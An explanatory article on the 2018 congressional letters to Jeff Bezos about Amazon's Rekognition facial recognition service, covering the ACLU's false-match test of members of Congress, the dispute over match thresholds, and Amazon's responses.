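# Congressional letters to Amazon about Rekognition, 2018–2019

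## Rekognition and the ACLU test of July 2018

Rekognition is a cloud service for analysing images and video that Amazon launched in late 2016. It can search a customer's photo database for a given face, and police were among the customers who used it that way. In May 2018 members of the US Congress began writing to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, about sales to police. They wrote again in July and November, and in 2019 the House Oversight Committee held hearings on facial recognition. Two publications by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) did much to start the dispute. In May 2018 it released records about Amazon's police customers, and in July it published a test in which Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to arrest photos of other people.

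### How a police search works

Rekognition comes without a database of faces, so the customer has to build one. A sheriff who runs a jail can use booking photos, which staff already take of everyone they admit. *Rekognition face matching*, a technical description from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing business that sells Rekognition, sets out the steps. The software finds the face in each photo, crops and straightens it, and converts it into a "face vector", a mathematical representation of the face. These vectors make up the searchable database. An officer then submits a probe photo, such as a still from a shop's camera. The software converts that face too, compares it with the faces in the database, and gives each pair a similarity score from 0 to 100. It reports the pairs that reach the match threshold, highest score first.

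The software uses a threshold of 80% unless the customer chooses another. AWS's current developer documentation, *SearchFacesByImage*, still lists 80% as the default.

How often a match with a given score is correct depends on whose faces are in the database, so a score of 80% does not mean there is an 80% chance that the photos show the same person. If the person in the probe photo is not in the database, every match is false, whatever its score. AWS concedes in *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*, its guide for the public, that even a score of 99% does not guarantee a correct match.

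No threshold eliminates errors, because scores for two photos of the same person overlap with scores for photos of two different people. Two photos of one person can score low because the light, the angle or a pair of sunglasses has changed how the face looks, and two strangers can score high because they look alike. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches between strangers, while raising it misses more pairs that show the same person.

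A training guide from the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, unintentionally shows how the choice of threshold affects results. The guide is in the file that resulted from the ACLU of Oregon's *Public records request related to the Amazon Rekognition facial recognition service* (2018). It includes a correct match that scored 96.03% and a wrong one that scored 94.66%. The wrong match involved O.J. Simpson, who had never been in the county's jail. A 95% threshold would have kept the correct match and excluded the wrong one, both by small margins, while a 99% threshold would have excluded both.

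The number of false matches also depends on the size of the database. Each added face is another possible lookalike, so a threshold that gives few false matches against a thousand faces may give many against a million. For this reason, AWS advises customers with large collections to take more care over the final decision.

### What the ACLU disclosed in May 2018

On 22 May 2018 the ACLU's California branches published emails and other documents that they and other ACLU branches had obtained under public records laws. The investigation had taken six months, according to the ACLU's *Emails Show How Amazon Is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*. The records concerned two customers, the Washington County sheriff and the city of Orlando, Florida.

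Washington County searched still photos. Its systems analyst had already described the project on Amazon's blog in *Using Amazon Rekognition to Identify Persons of Interest for Law Enforcement* (Adzima, 2017). According to the post, the office uploaded some 300,000 booking photos going back to 2001, and Rekognition processed them in about three days. For a trial, a detective supplied 20 photos of people whose identity he knew and the analysts did not. The analysts ran each photo through the system and picked the most similar face from the results. They identified 15 of the 20 people correctly.

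In Adzima's main success story, a man walked out of a hardware store with unpaid goods, and the self-checkout camera recorded his face. A Rekognition search returned four hits above 80%. One of the men looked familiar to the staff, and a detective then found him on Facebook wearing the same hoodie. The other hits were presumably false matches, but they did no harm because people reviewed the list and looked for further evidence. Willamette Week's *Amazon Sold Powerful Facial Recognition Software to the Washington County Sheriff* (2018) reports that the office was using the software as many as 20 times a day by May 2018.

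Adzima's published code also gives some idea of the threshold in use. The web version requested the five best matches and set no threshold, so Amazon's default would have applied. The phone version set a threshold of 0.85, probably meant as 85%, but on the scale of 0 to 100 in Amazon's current documentation, that value would exclude almost no matches.

Washington County paid very little for all this. The ACLU of Northern California dated both customers to 2017, but the county's bill for December 2016 covers about 36,000 photos and totals $31.48. A year later, when the county was processing its archive again on Amazon's separate cloud for government, the month's bill was $343.95. Such sums are probably too small to trigger a formal purchase, which may be why so few records existed. When the ACLU of Oregon asked for purchasing documents and for records of any public process beforehand, the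 sheriff's office replied "not applicable" to both, though it provided its bills. It also said it had no policy on facial recognition.

Amazon's sales staff contacted the county in January 2017 after noticing that it was using the new service. Over the following months they invited the analyst to speak at an Amazon conference, helped to edit the blog post and arranged a call with a company that sells body cameras to police. According to a February 2017 email, the sheriff's managers worried that the ACLU might see "the government getting in bed with big data". The county also signed a non-disclosure agreement to hear about Amazon's plans for the product, and later cited the agreement as a reason to withhold records, the ACLU of Northern California reported.

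Orlando was trying to recognize faces in live video, a more ambitious use. Under a December 2017 contract, Amazon offered the city 15 days of a senior consultant's time at $2,600 a day, then waived the full $39,000 fee as a "one time adoption incentive".

It was less clear how far Orlando had got. An Amazon executive had told a conference that Orlando had "cameras all over the city" and that Amazon searched the video in real time, as quoted in WHYY's *Orlando Police testing Amazon's real-time facial recognition*. The ACLU repeated this description in its first account. Two days after the release, the city's police chief, John Mina, said the pilot was much smaller, with three cameras in public places, five at police headquarters, and seven officers who had volunteered as test subjects, the Associated Press (2018) reported. Amazon then disowned the executive's description and apologised for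 the confusion, and by late June the city had ended the pilot, according to WLRN (2018). The ACLU was right that Amazon was helping a city to build live facial recognition, but the city was not yet using it to look for suspects.

The records also contain enquiries from police in California and Arizona and from "fusion centres", which pool information between agencies. Neighbouring Clackamas County had its own version working by November 2017. The ACLU could not establish how many governments had bought the service.

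### The test of 26 July 2018

Two months later, the ACLU of Northern California tested the software. Snow (2018) described the method in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The ACLU built a database from 25,000 publicly available arrest photos and searched it using public photos of every sitting member of the House and Senate. It used Rekognition's default settings, which set the threshold at 80%. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition matched 28 members to photos of other people. An independent expert verified the results, according to the ACLU's *Amazon Facial Surveillance Technology Falsely Identifies 28 Members of Congress with Mugshots* (2018).

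The test ran one search for each of the 535 members of Congress, or about 13.4 million face comparisons in total. If each of the 28 misidentified members counts as one false match, the software made an error about once in 480,000 comparisons. It misidentified 5.2% of the members. Both figures describe the same result, so supporters and critics of the technology can each cite the one that favors their position. The 5.2% figure is more useful for police, because an officer runs a whole search and acts on what comes back.

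The share of people falsely matched would be higher with a bigger database. If the false-match rate per comparison stayed the same and each comparison were an independent chance of error, a search of 300,000 photos, the size of Washington County's archive, would produce at least one false match for nearly half of the people who were not in it. This is a rough extrapolation. The county's photos show only about 200,000 different people, which would lower the figure to about a third, and stills from a shop camera will score differently from public photos of politicians.

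The ACLU maintained that its test mirrored the Oregon sheriff's use of Rekognition, and the published code supports this for the database and the threshold. The test left out the person who reviews the results. Singer (2018) reported in *Amazon's Facial Recognition Wrongly Identifies 28 Lawmakers, A.C.L.U. Says* that this omission was among Amazon's objections, as was the choice of threshold, which Amazon said police should set at 95%. Snow gave no scores for the 28 matches, so the number that would have disappeared at 95% cannot be determined from his account. The ACLU also did not measure missed matches, which become more common at a higher threshold.

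### The racial disparity

The finding about race drew the most attention. Snow wrote that nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up only 20% of Congress. That is 11 of the 28 matches. The published list of names seems to contain 12 (six Black and six Latino members), but the ACLU's own figure is the more cautious one to use. The rates below are calculated from Snow's percentages; the ACLU did not publish them.

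| Group | Members | False matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of colour | about 107 | 11 | about 10% |
| Other members | about 428 | 17 | about 4% |
| All of Congress | 535 | 28 | 5.2% |

Members of colour were thus about two and a half times as likely as other members to be falsely matched. If race made no difference, 20% of the 28 false matches, or five or six, would be members of colour on average. The probability of getting 11 or more is about 1.5% on a one-sided binomial test, and of getting 12 or more, about 0.5%. Chance is therefore a possible but unlikely explanation. Snow could also point to earlier academic research that had found facial recognition less accurate for darker-skinned faces and for women.

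The 28 errors are enough to justify a larger test, but they leave the size of the gap much less certain than its existence. The 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.2 to about 5.

The cause is uncertain too. False matches depend on the faces in the database as well as on the software. If the arrest photos contained a large share of Black and Latino people, then Black and Latino members of Congress had more potential lookalikes and would be falsely matched more often, even if the software handled every group equally well. Snow did not report the racial make-up of the 25,000 photos. The distinction makes little difference to someone the police stop by mistake, since a real jail's database may well be skewed in the same way, but it matters a good deal for the charge that Rekognition itself is biased. Snow told Singer that the test "confirms that facial recognition is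 flawed, biased and dangerous", but 28 matches against an undescribed set of photos cannot confirm all of that.

The ACLU's $12.33 test had political force because its 535 subjects were members of Congress, who could take up the issue in committee. The 28 belonged to both parties and included six members of the Congressional Black Caucus, which had already written to Bezos in May. One of the six was John Lewis of Georgia, a veteran of the civil rights movement. Lewis and Jimmy Gomez of California wrote to Bezos on the day the ACLU published the result. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Luis Gutiérrez of Illinois and Mark DeSaulnier of California sent him a separate letter the same day. Gomez and Lacy Clay of Missouri, both among the 28, sat on the House Oversight Committee when it took up facial recognition in 2019.

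## The letters to Jeff Bezos in May and July 2018

Between May and July 2018, members of Congress sent Bezos four letters about Rekognition. Two followed the ACLU's release of police records on 22 May, and two followed its test of the software on 26 July. The members who wrote in May knew of two police customers but had no figures on how often the software was wrong. By July, they knew that the software had falsely matched 28 members of Congress in the test, and several of those 28 wrote to Bezos.

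### The Congressional Black Caucus

The Congressional Black Caucus, the organisation of Black members of Congress, wrote to Jeff Bezos about two months before the test. The Washington Post newsletter *The Cybersecurity 202* reported that the caucus and two House Democrats, Keith Ellison and Emanuel Cleaver, had sent separate letters "late last week". Ellison and Cleaver wrote on Friday 25 May, so the caucus probably wrote on 24 or 25 May. The ACLU cited the caucus's letter on 18 June in a press release accompanying its *Letter from Shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition* (2018).

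The caucus's chairman, Cedric Richmond of Louisiana, warned of "profound negative unintended consequences" for African Americans, undocumented immigrants and protesters, according to The Hill's *Lawmakers sound alarm over Amazon face recognition software*. Police already watch communities of colour more closely, he wrote, so any new police technology will affect those communities most. He also objected to the FBI labelling Black racial justice activists "Black Identity Extremists", which he took as a sign that law enforcement was likely to misuse such a tool.

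The remedy he proposed addressed only part of the concern. As Singer reported, the caucus urged Bezos to hire more lawyers, engineers and data scientists of colour, who could help to calibrate the software and account for racial bias. That might reduce false matches, but it would not help a protester whom the police had identified correctly, and more accurate software would make such identifications easier. News reports of the letter mention no deadline or list of questions.

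### Twelve requests from Ellison and Cleaver

Ellison, of Minnesota, and Cleaver, of Missouri, sent Bezos twelve numbered requests for information and asked for answers by 20 June (*Ellison-Cleaver Letter To Jeff Bezos*, 2018). An aide to Ellison told The Intercept that the aim was to establish at least a baseline of congressional oversight of Amazon. Congress had held hearings on Facebook less than two months before the letter.

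Four of the requests were about customers. The two members asked for the names of all police agencies that used Rekognition, agencies that AWS had offered it to or helped to set it up, and private companies building police products on it. They also asked which police customers had faced investigations, lawsuits or reprimands for unlawful or discriminatory policing. One of the four requests also covered all written communications between Amazon and police about the service. The ACLU had obtained some of these messages from public agencies, but public records laws do not apply to private companies, and only Amazon was likely to have the full list of its customers.

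The lawmakers separately asked Bezos for the names of government customers who searched for faces in real time rather than in still photos. Real-time use was in dispute, since Orlando's police chief had contradicted the ACLU's account of that city's cameras the day before.

Three requests concerned errors and bias. Ellison and Cleaver asked for the results of any independent audits by race, gender, age and skin tone, the steps AWS had taken to correct any disparities, and its precautions against customers breaking federal civil rights law. They cited a 2012 paper on demographics and face recognition and the 2018 study *Gender Shades*. Neither showed how Rekognition performed. The 2012 paper predated the product, and *Gender Shades* measured how often other companies' software misjudged a person's gender, which is a different task from matching two photos of a face. Amazon's own audits would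 therefore have been valuable, but the letter asked only for independent ones. If Amazon had tested the software only in-house, it could truthfully have said that it had nothing to provide.

In a separate request, Ellison and Cleaver asked for Amazon's emails and documents about body cameras. A camera manufacturer was recommending Rekognition on Amazon's website as an addition to its product, and the two feared that cameras meant to hold officers to account would become "surveillance devices aimed at the public". Cleaver had long wanted police to wear body cameras, and in 2015 he helped secure $22.5 million in federal money for them, The Intercept reported.

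In the last three requests, the members asked for Amazon's terms of use, the warnings it gave customers about errors and bias, and its measures to keep officers from relying on Rekognition in the field, where a wrong identification could lead to an arrest or the use of force. None of the twelve requests mentioned the match threshold, which was central to Amazon's defence two months later, though the request about warnings came closest.

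Eight of the twelve requests were for names, test results or documents, which Amazon would have had to provide or visibly withhold. The other four were for descriptions of its warnings and precautions, which a company can keep general.

Amazon does not seem to have published a reply, though it may have replied privately. When members of Congress complained to Bezos in November about inadequate answers, they cited letters of 26 and 27 July, and the passage TechSpot quoted did not mention the May letters. Amazon defended the product to the press in general terms. A spokesperson asked The Hill to imagine a ban on selling computers because some buyers might use them illegally, and added that Amazon suspends customers who break the law. Cleaver was unpersuaded and said there should be no profit motive in law enforcement. According to Singer, Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at AWS,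 wrote in June that Amazon had received no reports of police abusing Rekognition. That would be little reassurance if Amazon did not check how police used it.

### Markey, Gutiérrez and DeSaulnier

Three Democrats whom Rekognition had falsely matched to mugshots, Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Luis Gutiérrez and Mark DeSaulnier, wrote to Bezos on 26 July 2018. They conceded that facial recognition "might provide a valuable law enforcement tool" (The Hill, *Dems lash out at Amazon over facial recognition software misidentification*), but doubted whether Amazon should be selling it to police yet. They asked for answers by 20 August.

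The letter contained seven questions, according to Engadget's *Lawmakers still want details from Amazon on its facial recognition tech* (2018). That article, Singer's report and BuzzFeed News' *Members Of Congress Mismatched To Mugshots By Amazon Tech Demand A Meeting* between them describe requests on the following points, some of which were probably parts of a single question:

- how Amazon tested Rekognition for accuracy and bias, and what its bias assessments had found
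- which government agencies used the service
- which law enforcement and intelligence agencies Amazon had communicated with about it
- whether those law enforcement agencies had ever been under investigation
- what protections Rekognition contained for the rights of innocent people
- whether Amazon audited its law enforcement customers
- whether the software worked with police body cameras

The members may have asked about children as well, because Amazon's reply referred to the federal law on children's online privacy.

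Much of this repeated what Ellison and Cleaver had requested in May, which is further reason to think that Amazon had not answered them in public. Two of the changes were improvements. The question about bias now covered Amazon's own assessments, so Amazon could no longer use the lack of an independent audit as an excuse. The question about audits tested Amazon's defence since May that its terms forbid illegal use, because such a ban has little effect if nobody looks for violations. But none of the three articles mentions a request for Amazon's correspondence with police, the broadest of the demands in May.

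In a statement quoted in Identity Week's *Senator calls for face tech oversight after damaging test*, Markey also called for a comprehensive privacy law that would cover facial recognition and let people refuse to have their data collected.

### Gomez, Lewis and the request for a meeting

Representatives Jimmy Gomez and John Lewis asked for "an immediate meeting" with Bezos to discuss how to fix the technology's defects. They also wanted its developers to consult regularly with "diverse stakeholders", especially civil rights experts and advocates.

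Accounts of the letter differ on its date and signers because Gomez and Lewis released it before it was finished. They gave the text, with only their two names on it, to BuzzFeed News on 26 July, while Gomez's office was still collecting signatures. The ACLU announced the same day that the two had written to Bezos. The final version went to Amazon on 27 July with 25 signers, the number The Washington Times (2018) reported that day. Gomez's office later confirmed the date in a press release that survives in California Life HD's *Congressman Jimmy Gomez Calls on Amazon to Answer Questions About Moratorium*, and the November letter to Bezos used it too.

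The additional signers included Yvette Clarke of New York and Barbara Lee of California, according to VentureBeat's *Rep. Gomez demands answers from Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos on facial recognition* (2020). Another signer was Tom Garrett of Virginia, a Republican whom Rekognition had also falsely matched. Garrett told The Washington Times that the technology "isn't ready for prime time" and that its risks to basic liberties outweighed its benefits. His signature made this the only one of the four letters with known support from both parties.

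Lewis went further in his own statement than in the letter, telling The Hill that police should not use the technology until the civil rights problems "are confronted and accuracy is guaranteed". Taken literally, his statement called for a permanent halt, since no threshold eliminates errors, whereas the letter he had signed treated the errors as faults that Amazon could repair.

### What Amazon was obliged to do

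| Date (2018) | Signers | Main request | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 or 25 May (probable) | Congressional Black Caucus, through Richmond | A change in hiring | None reported |
| 25 May | Ellison and Cleaver | Names, documents and answers on twelve points | 20 June |
| 26 July | Markey, Gutiérrez and DeSaulnier | Answers to seven questions | 20 August |
| 27 July (public on 26 July) | Gomez, Lewis, Garrett and 22 others | A meeting with Bezos and consultation with civil rights experts | "Immediate" |

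Amazon had no legal duty to respond to any of the letters. A member of Congress acting alone cannot force a private company to produce documents or answer questions, and neither can a caucus, an association of members with shared aims. The House and the Senate hold that power and delegate it to their committees, which can issue subpoenas, formal orders to testify or hand over records. Anyone who wilfully defies a subpoena risks prosecution for contempt of Congress and up to a year in jail, but the full chamber normally has to refer the case and the Justice Department has to agree to prosecute.

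A subpoena was unlikely in the summer of 2018 because Republicans held the majority in both chambers and therefore chaired the committees, while nearly all the known signers were Democrats. Ellison and Cleaver sent a copy of their letter to Attorney General Jeff Sessions, whose department enforces federal civil rights law, but this did not oblige Amazon to answer.

Companies often reply to such letters anyway. The members of Congress who send them vote on legislation and may chair a committee after the next election, and ignoring a letter can lead to embarrassing news coverage. The pressure works better when outsiders can tell whether the company has complied. Ellison and Cleaver, for example, could say publicly if they had not received a customer list by 20 June. A meeting is easier to grant and produces less that outsiders can check. Gomez eventually had nearly a dozen meetings with Amazon,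 and he told VentureBeat in 2020 that they had produced few results.

The members of Congress asked for less than Amazon's other critics did. In May, civil liberties groups demanded that Amazon stop selling facial recognition to police. The ACLU of Washington planned to deliver the same demand to Amazon's Seattle headquarters on 18 June, with more than 150,000 petition signatures and a letter from nearly 70 organisations. Ellison and Cleaver made no such demand, and none appears in the published accounts of the other three letters. Markey and his colleagues came closest when they questioned whether the sales should be happening "at this time".

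The difference matters because a company can fix errors and keep selling. When Amazon objected to the threshold in the ACLU's test, Snow replied that changing it would not remove the danger and could make it worse, since his main concern was the government's ability to track protesters and immigrants.

### Questions to the government

On 27 July the chairs of the Black, Hispanic and Asian Pacific American caucuses issued a joint statement as the Congressional Tri-Caucus. In CAPAC's *Tri-Caucus Chairs Statement On Amazon Rekognition* (2018), they asked the technology industry and law enforcement to take their concerns seriously and hold "an open and honest discussion" with their members. They asked Amazon no questions and set no date.

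Markey and two other Democratic senators, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Cory Booker of New Jersey, wrote to 39 federal law enforcement agencies on 27 July, rather than to Amazon, according to Decipher's *Senators question law enforcement agencies on use of facial recognition*. The recipients ranged from the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement to the police at the National Zoo. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Booker, Markey Question 39 Federal Law-Enforcement Agencies About Facial Recognition Policies* lists the ten questions in full. They covered each agency's use of the technology, the databases it searched, any audits for accuracy and bias, and any searches in public places or in real time. The senators also asked which companies had supplied the software. Honest answers would have revealed Amazon's federal customers without Amazon's help, but not its local ones, such as the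 Washington County sheriff.

Four days later the same three senators, with Senator Chris Coons of Delaware and Representative Jerrold Nadler of New York, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative and audit agency, to study the commercial market for facial recognition, government use of it and the safeguards against abuse (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Nadler, Coons, Markey, Booker Ask GAO to Study Commercial and Government*, 2018). Many of the questions were ones Markey had just sent to Bezos, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. Lawmakers Call for Investigation Into Use and Abuse of Face Recognition*. Unlike individual members of Congress, the GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records. The five also asked it to buy commercial facial recognition products and test them for racial disparities, as the ACLU had done with Rekognition.

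## Amazon's reply of August 2018 and the questions left open

Amazon replied to Senator Markey and Representatives Gutiérrez and DeSaulnier on 20 August 2018, the deadline they had set. Michael Punke, head of public policy at AWS, signed the letter. He readily gave Amazon's opinions and described its customers' duties, but supplied few of the names and test results the three had requested.

| Subject | Punke's response | Outcome |
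|---|---|---|
| Accuracy testing | Reported one test by Amazon, with no false matches of members of Congress and no missed-match rate | Answered in part |
| Bias assessments | Gave no results by race or sex | Passed over |
| Government customers | Declined to name them | Refused |
| Safeguards against police misuse | Relied on Amazon's Acceptable Use Policy | Answered in general terms |
| Children's privacy | Made customers responsible for complying with the law | Answered |
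| Whether police should have the technology | Opposed a ban, but called it reasonable for government to set confidence levels for police | Answered |

The three lawmakers had also asked whether any of the agencies had been under investigation, but they could not check this without customers' names. Gizmodo reported that the client page on Amazon's website named only one local law enforcement agency.

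The Acceptable Use Policy, which applies to all AWS customers, prohibits illegal activities and violations of other people's rights. Matt Wood of AWS had already cited it in June, when he wrote that Amazon cuts off customers who break it. In Privacy SOS's *Hear no evil, see no evil*, the ACLU of Massachusetts contrasted this with a remark that Teresa Carlson, an Amazon vice president, made in July about government agencies: "we often don't know everything they're actually utilizing the tool for". A cloud company has a legitimate reason not to look inside its customers' databases, which in this case hold police records. But it will then learn of a violation only if someone complains, and a person whom the police wrongly stop may never find out that Rekognition was involved. The ban on illegal use also restricted police little in 2018, because hardly any American law governed their use of facial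 recognition.

Punke's answer about children had a similar weakness. The federal law in question, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, governs commercial websites and apps that collect data from children under 13. The maker of an educational app can reasonably be held responsible for complying with it, but the law probably does not cover a sheriff's jail database, which is not a commercial online service.

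The bias results were the most serious omission. The ACLU's 28 false matches pointed to a racial disparity but could not establish its size or cause, and Amazon could have run a much larger test at trivial cost. The company had already received one public request for such data, and in May, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon urged to disclose public bias testing data* (2018) recorded that it had not responded.

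Outside researchers published error rates for Amazon's software in January 2019, and Wood (2019), in *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*, called their conclusions false. Wood pointed out that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as a person's gender, and that a separate tool matches faces. Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher who had studied software from IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, gave her results in testimony printed in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). The programs misjudged the gender of at most 1% of lighter-skinned men but, in the worst case, more than 30% of darker-skinned women. Wood's distinction was valid, but Amazon could have settled the matter with its own figures for face matching, which Markey had asked for.

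### From 80% to 99%

Amazon's main defence against the ACLU's test was that the ACLU had used the wrong match threshold. In a statement on 26 July quoted in Inverse's *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software*, the company called an 80% threshold acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but not for identifying people. AWS spokeswoman Nina Lindsey told Singer that Amazon recommended 95% to police.

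The statement also described the threshold as the "percentage likelihood that Rekognition found a match". This is wrong, because a similarity score is not a probability. An officer who believed it would think a score of 95% meant the software had the wrong person only one time in twenty.

On 27 July, Wood raised the recommendation to 99% in a second blog post. He wrote that Amazon would "continue to recommend" that police use nothing lower, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). The word "continue" is hard to reconcile with the 95% figure Lindsey had given the day before, and it is unclear which threshold Amazon had been recommending to police until then.

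The ACLU (2018) replied that Amazon had moved its threshold from 80% to 95% to 99% in 48 hours. Starting at 80% is a little unfair, since that was the setting for all customers and not Amazon's advice to police. But the ACLU had a better example in a 2017 blog post that Amazon had helped edit, about the Washington County system. The ACLU took the threshold in that post to be 85%, though the published code was probably even more permissive. Amazon had helped publish instructions for a police search that met neither of the standards it announced a year later.

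The default confidence threshold stayed at 80%. The ACLU noted that Rekognition never prompted customers to say what they were using it for, so a sheriff who kept the default had the same setting as someone sorting holiday photos. It also found that Amazon's website recommended 80% for "Face-Based User Verification", which seemed to contradict the company's claim that 80% was unsuitable for identifying people.

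That second criticism is weaker than it looks. Singer described the example on Amazon's site as a comparison between an employee's face and the photo on a work badge. That takes one comparison, whereas a police search compares a face with every photo in the database. In the ACLU's own test, the software made an error about once in 480,000 comparisons. That rate is harmless when checking one badge, but it is a problem for a jail that compares each face with 300,000 photos. A threshold that is sensible for badge checks can therefore be reckless for police searches, though Amazon's examples of hot dogs and chairs did little to explain this.

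According to GeekWire, Wood compared the threshold to an oven's temperature, saying nobody throws away an oven because a wrong setting might burn the pizza. Amazon, however, had chosen Rekognition's default threshold. Raising it for everyone might have inconvenienced other customers, but Amazon could, without an act of Congress, have written 99% into its police contracts or offered police a separate version with a fixed minimum. Gizmodo observed at the time that outsiders did not know whether police were using the 99% setting.

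Punke's suggestion that government might set confidence levels for police also came from Wood's post. Wood had proposed only that government specify the threshold, though some news outlets thought he wanted it to supervise the technology's development, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*. Such a rule would bind the police and leave Amazon free to sell as before. It would also be hard to write. Each company's software scores faces on its own scale, so 99% in Rekognition may correspond to a different number in a competitor's product. A threshold that works for a small town's photos may also produce many false matches in a state's larger collection. A legal limit on the rate of false matches would avoid both problems, but enforcing it would require the kind of test results that Amazon was withholding.

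### Amazon's repeat of the test

Punke cited as evidence for the 99% threshold an experiment that Wood had first reported on 27 July. Amazon compared photos of members of Congress with more than 850,000 faces at that threshold, and Rekognition misidentified none of the members.

Amazon's result was better than the ACLU acknowledged. Amazon used a database 34 times the size of the ACLU's, so if Rekognition had made errors at the rate the ACLU found, Amazon would have seen about 950 false matches. It saw none, which is difficult to explain unless the higher threshold prevented most of them.

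But Amazon changed the photos as well as the threshold. A proper comparison would need both sets of photos tested at both thresholds, and the two tests cover only two of those four combinations.

| Photos searched | 80% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ACLU's 25,000 arrest photos | 28 members falsely matched | Not published |
| Amazon's 850,000 faces | Not published | No members falsely matched |

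Wood suggested that the ACLU's choice of photos might have skewed its results. If so, Amazon's choice of photos could have skewed Amazon's results too. Biometric Update added that Wood had not explained how Amazon would keep its customers from making the same mistake. Police also search arrest photos, so any problem with the ACLU's database may also affect theirs. Amazon could have rerun its own test at 80%, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the threshold.

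Zero errors in 535 searches is also consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a false match in up to about one search in 180. For the roughly 107 members of colour, the upper limit is about one in 36. Because no group had any errors, the experiment could not show whether the disparity had disappeared or errors had become too rare for a sample of this size to reveal it.

The largest gap in Punke's account concerned missed matches, the correct matches that the software failed to make. A count of false matches means little without a count of missed ones, because a program that never reported a match would also have misidentified no members of Congress. Amazon could have measured missed matches by adding a second photo of each member to the database and counting how many Rekognition found. Washington County's training guide suggests that a 99% threshold could exclude correct matches,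 since the one it showed had scored 96.03% and an officer using Amazon's recommended setting would never have seen it.

Missed matches also complicate Amazon's other argument, that people make the final decision. Lindsey and Wood both said that police used Rekognition "almost exclusively" to narrow the field for human review. That describes a search that returns several candidates, which gives police a reason to set the threshold low. A detective who follows the 99% rule will often get one name or none, leaving little to narrow. Amazon could fairly recommend both a high threshold and human review, but each is likely to weaken the other, and Punke's letter contained no data on how they worked together.

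Wood cited a finding by NIST, the US agency that tests facial recognition, that human experts and algorithms made the most accurate judgements when working together. This reasonably supports human review, although a patrol officer using a phone is not necessarily an expert. Snow worried about the opposite effect, that a false report of an earlier weapons arrest would bias an officer before an encounter began.

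### The unpublished photos

Amazon's fairest criticism was that the ACLU had not published its data. Outsiders could not rerun the search on the same 25,000 photos at a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%, or check whether Black and Latino people were overrepresented in them. The ACLU replied that it was protecting the privacy of the people in the photos, and that a Stanford professor had verified the results.

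The privacy argument has some force. Many people who are arrested are never convicted, and although their photos were already public, releasing them as a collection would have spread them further. But this did not justify withholding the 28 similarity scores or a summary of the database by race, neither of which would have exposed anyone. The scores would have shown how many of the false matches remained at 95% and at 99%, and might have quickly settled the argument over thresholds. The professor's verification helped answer any suspicion that the ACLU had invented its results, but Amazon had not disputed that the software made the matches, and Wood wrote that he would expect false ones at 80%.

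TechSpot's *Lawmakers still seeking details on Amazon's facial recognition software* exaggerated in reporting that the ACLU "did not publish its methodology". Snow had given the number and type of photos, the settings and the people searched for, which was enough for Amazon to attempt its own version of the test.

### The letter of 29 November 2018

Markey wrote to Bezos again on 29 November, this time with seven House Democrats: Gomez, Gutiérrez, Lewis, Judy Chu and Ro Khanna of California, Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, and Pramila Jayapal, whose district includes Seattle, where Amazon is based. They complained that Amazon had "failed to provide sufficient answers" to the letters of 26 and 27 July, and gave it until 13 December to respond, Euronews (2018) reported.

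One of the eight signers' two new grounds for concern was an October BuzzFeed News investigation into Orlando's police. The city had ended its pilot in June, but the signers wrote that officers had begun sending video of bystanders to Amazon's servers for analysis. They also wrote that such pilots lacked "key internal and external policy guidelines" and that Amazon had reportedly given the officers no hands-on training, according to BuzzFeed News' *House Democrats Just Sent A Third Letter To Amazon*. If that was accurate, it weakened Amazon's defence, because a recommended threshold can protect people only if officers know about it.

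The other was a report in the Daily Beast that AWS representatives had met Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, to discuss uses for Rekognition. Amazon did not deny the contact. In a statement reprinted in Fox Business' *Amazon's facial recognition software*, AWS said that it had joined other technology companies at "boot camps" sponsored by the consultancy McKinsey, where Rekognition was discussed, and then "followed up with customers who were interested". Amazon presented this as normal sales practice, and it probably was, but the signers were concerned that Amazon treated marketing Rekognition to ICE as normal.

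Most of the questions reported in Commercial Integrator's *Congressional Leaders Express Civil Rights Concerns about Amazon Facial Recognition* (2018) were more specific versions of those from July. The members asked for the results of Amazon's internal accuracy and bias assessments, how often it ran them, and whether anyone independent had verified them. They asked whether Amazon audited police use for secret surveillance, discrimination and breaches of its own terms, so a general reference to the Acceptable Use Policy would no longer be enough of an answer. They also asked whether Rekognition protected innocent people in police databases, whether it was connected to body cameras or public camera networks, and whether it could automatically delete unused biometric data. The press accounts mention no new request for the customer list that Punke had refused to provide.

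Gomez dismissed Amazon's answer to the July letters as a "paste job" in an interview with BuzzFeed News. The record largely supports him. Wood had already covered the Acceptable Use Policy and the case against a ban in a June blog post, and the 99% threshold, the 850,000-face experiment and the idea of government-set confidence levels in another on 27 July. Punke's letter added little to those posts except Amazon's position on children's privacy. The members had asked for information that was not already on Amazon's blog, although the answers were not wrong for being old, and a company can hardly be expected to invent a new policy for each correspondent.

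Amazon does not appear to have published a reply to the November letter, though it could have replied in private, and it gave BuzzFeed News no immediate comment. On 15 January 2019, a month after the deadline, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Bezos that he had "refused to provide meaningful answers to Congressional inquiries", including basic facts about government customers. The ACLU and Human Rights Watch (2019) published the letter. The groups also wrote that the FBI was piloting Rekognition, and criticised Bezos for suggesting that society would develop an "immune response" to such technologies. They were campaigning against the product, so their opinion of Amazon's answers is not neutral.

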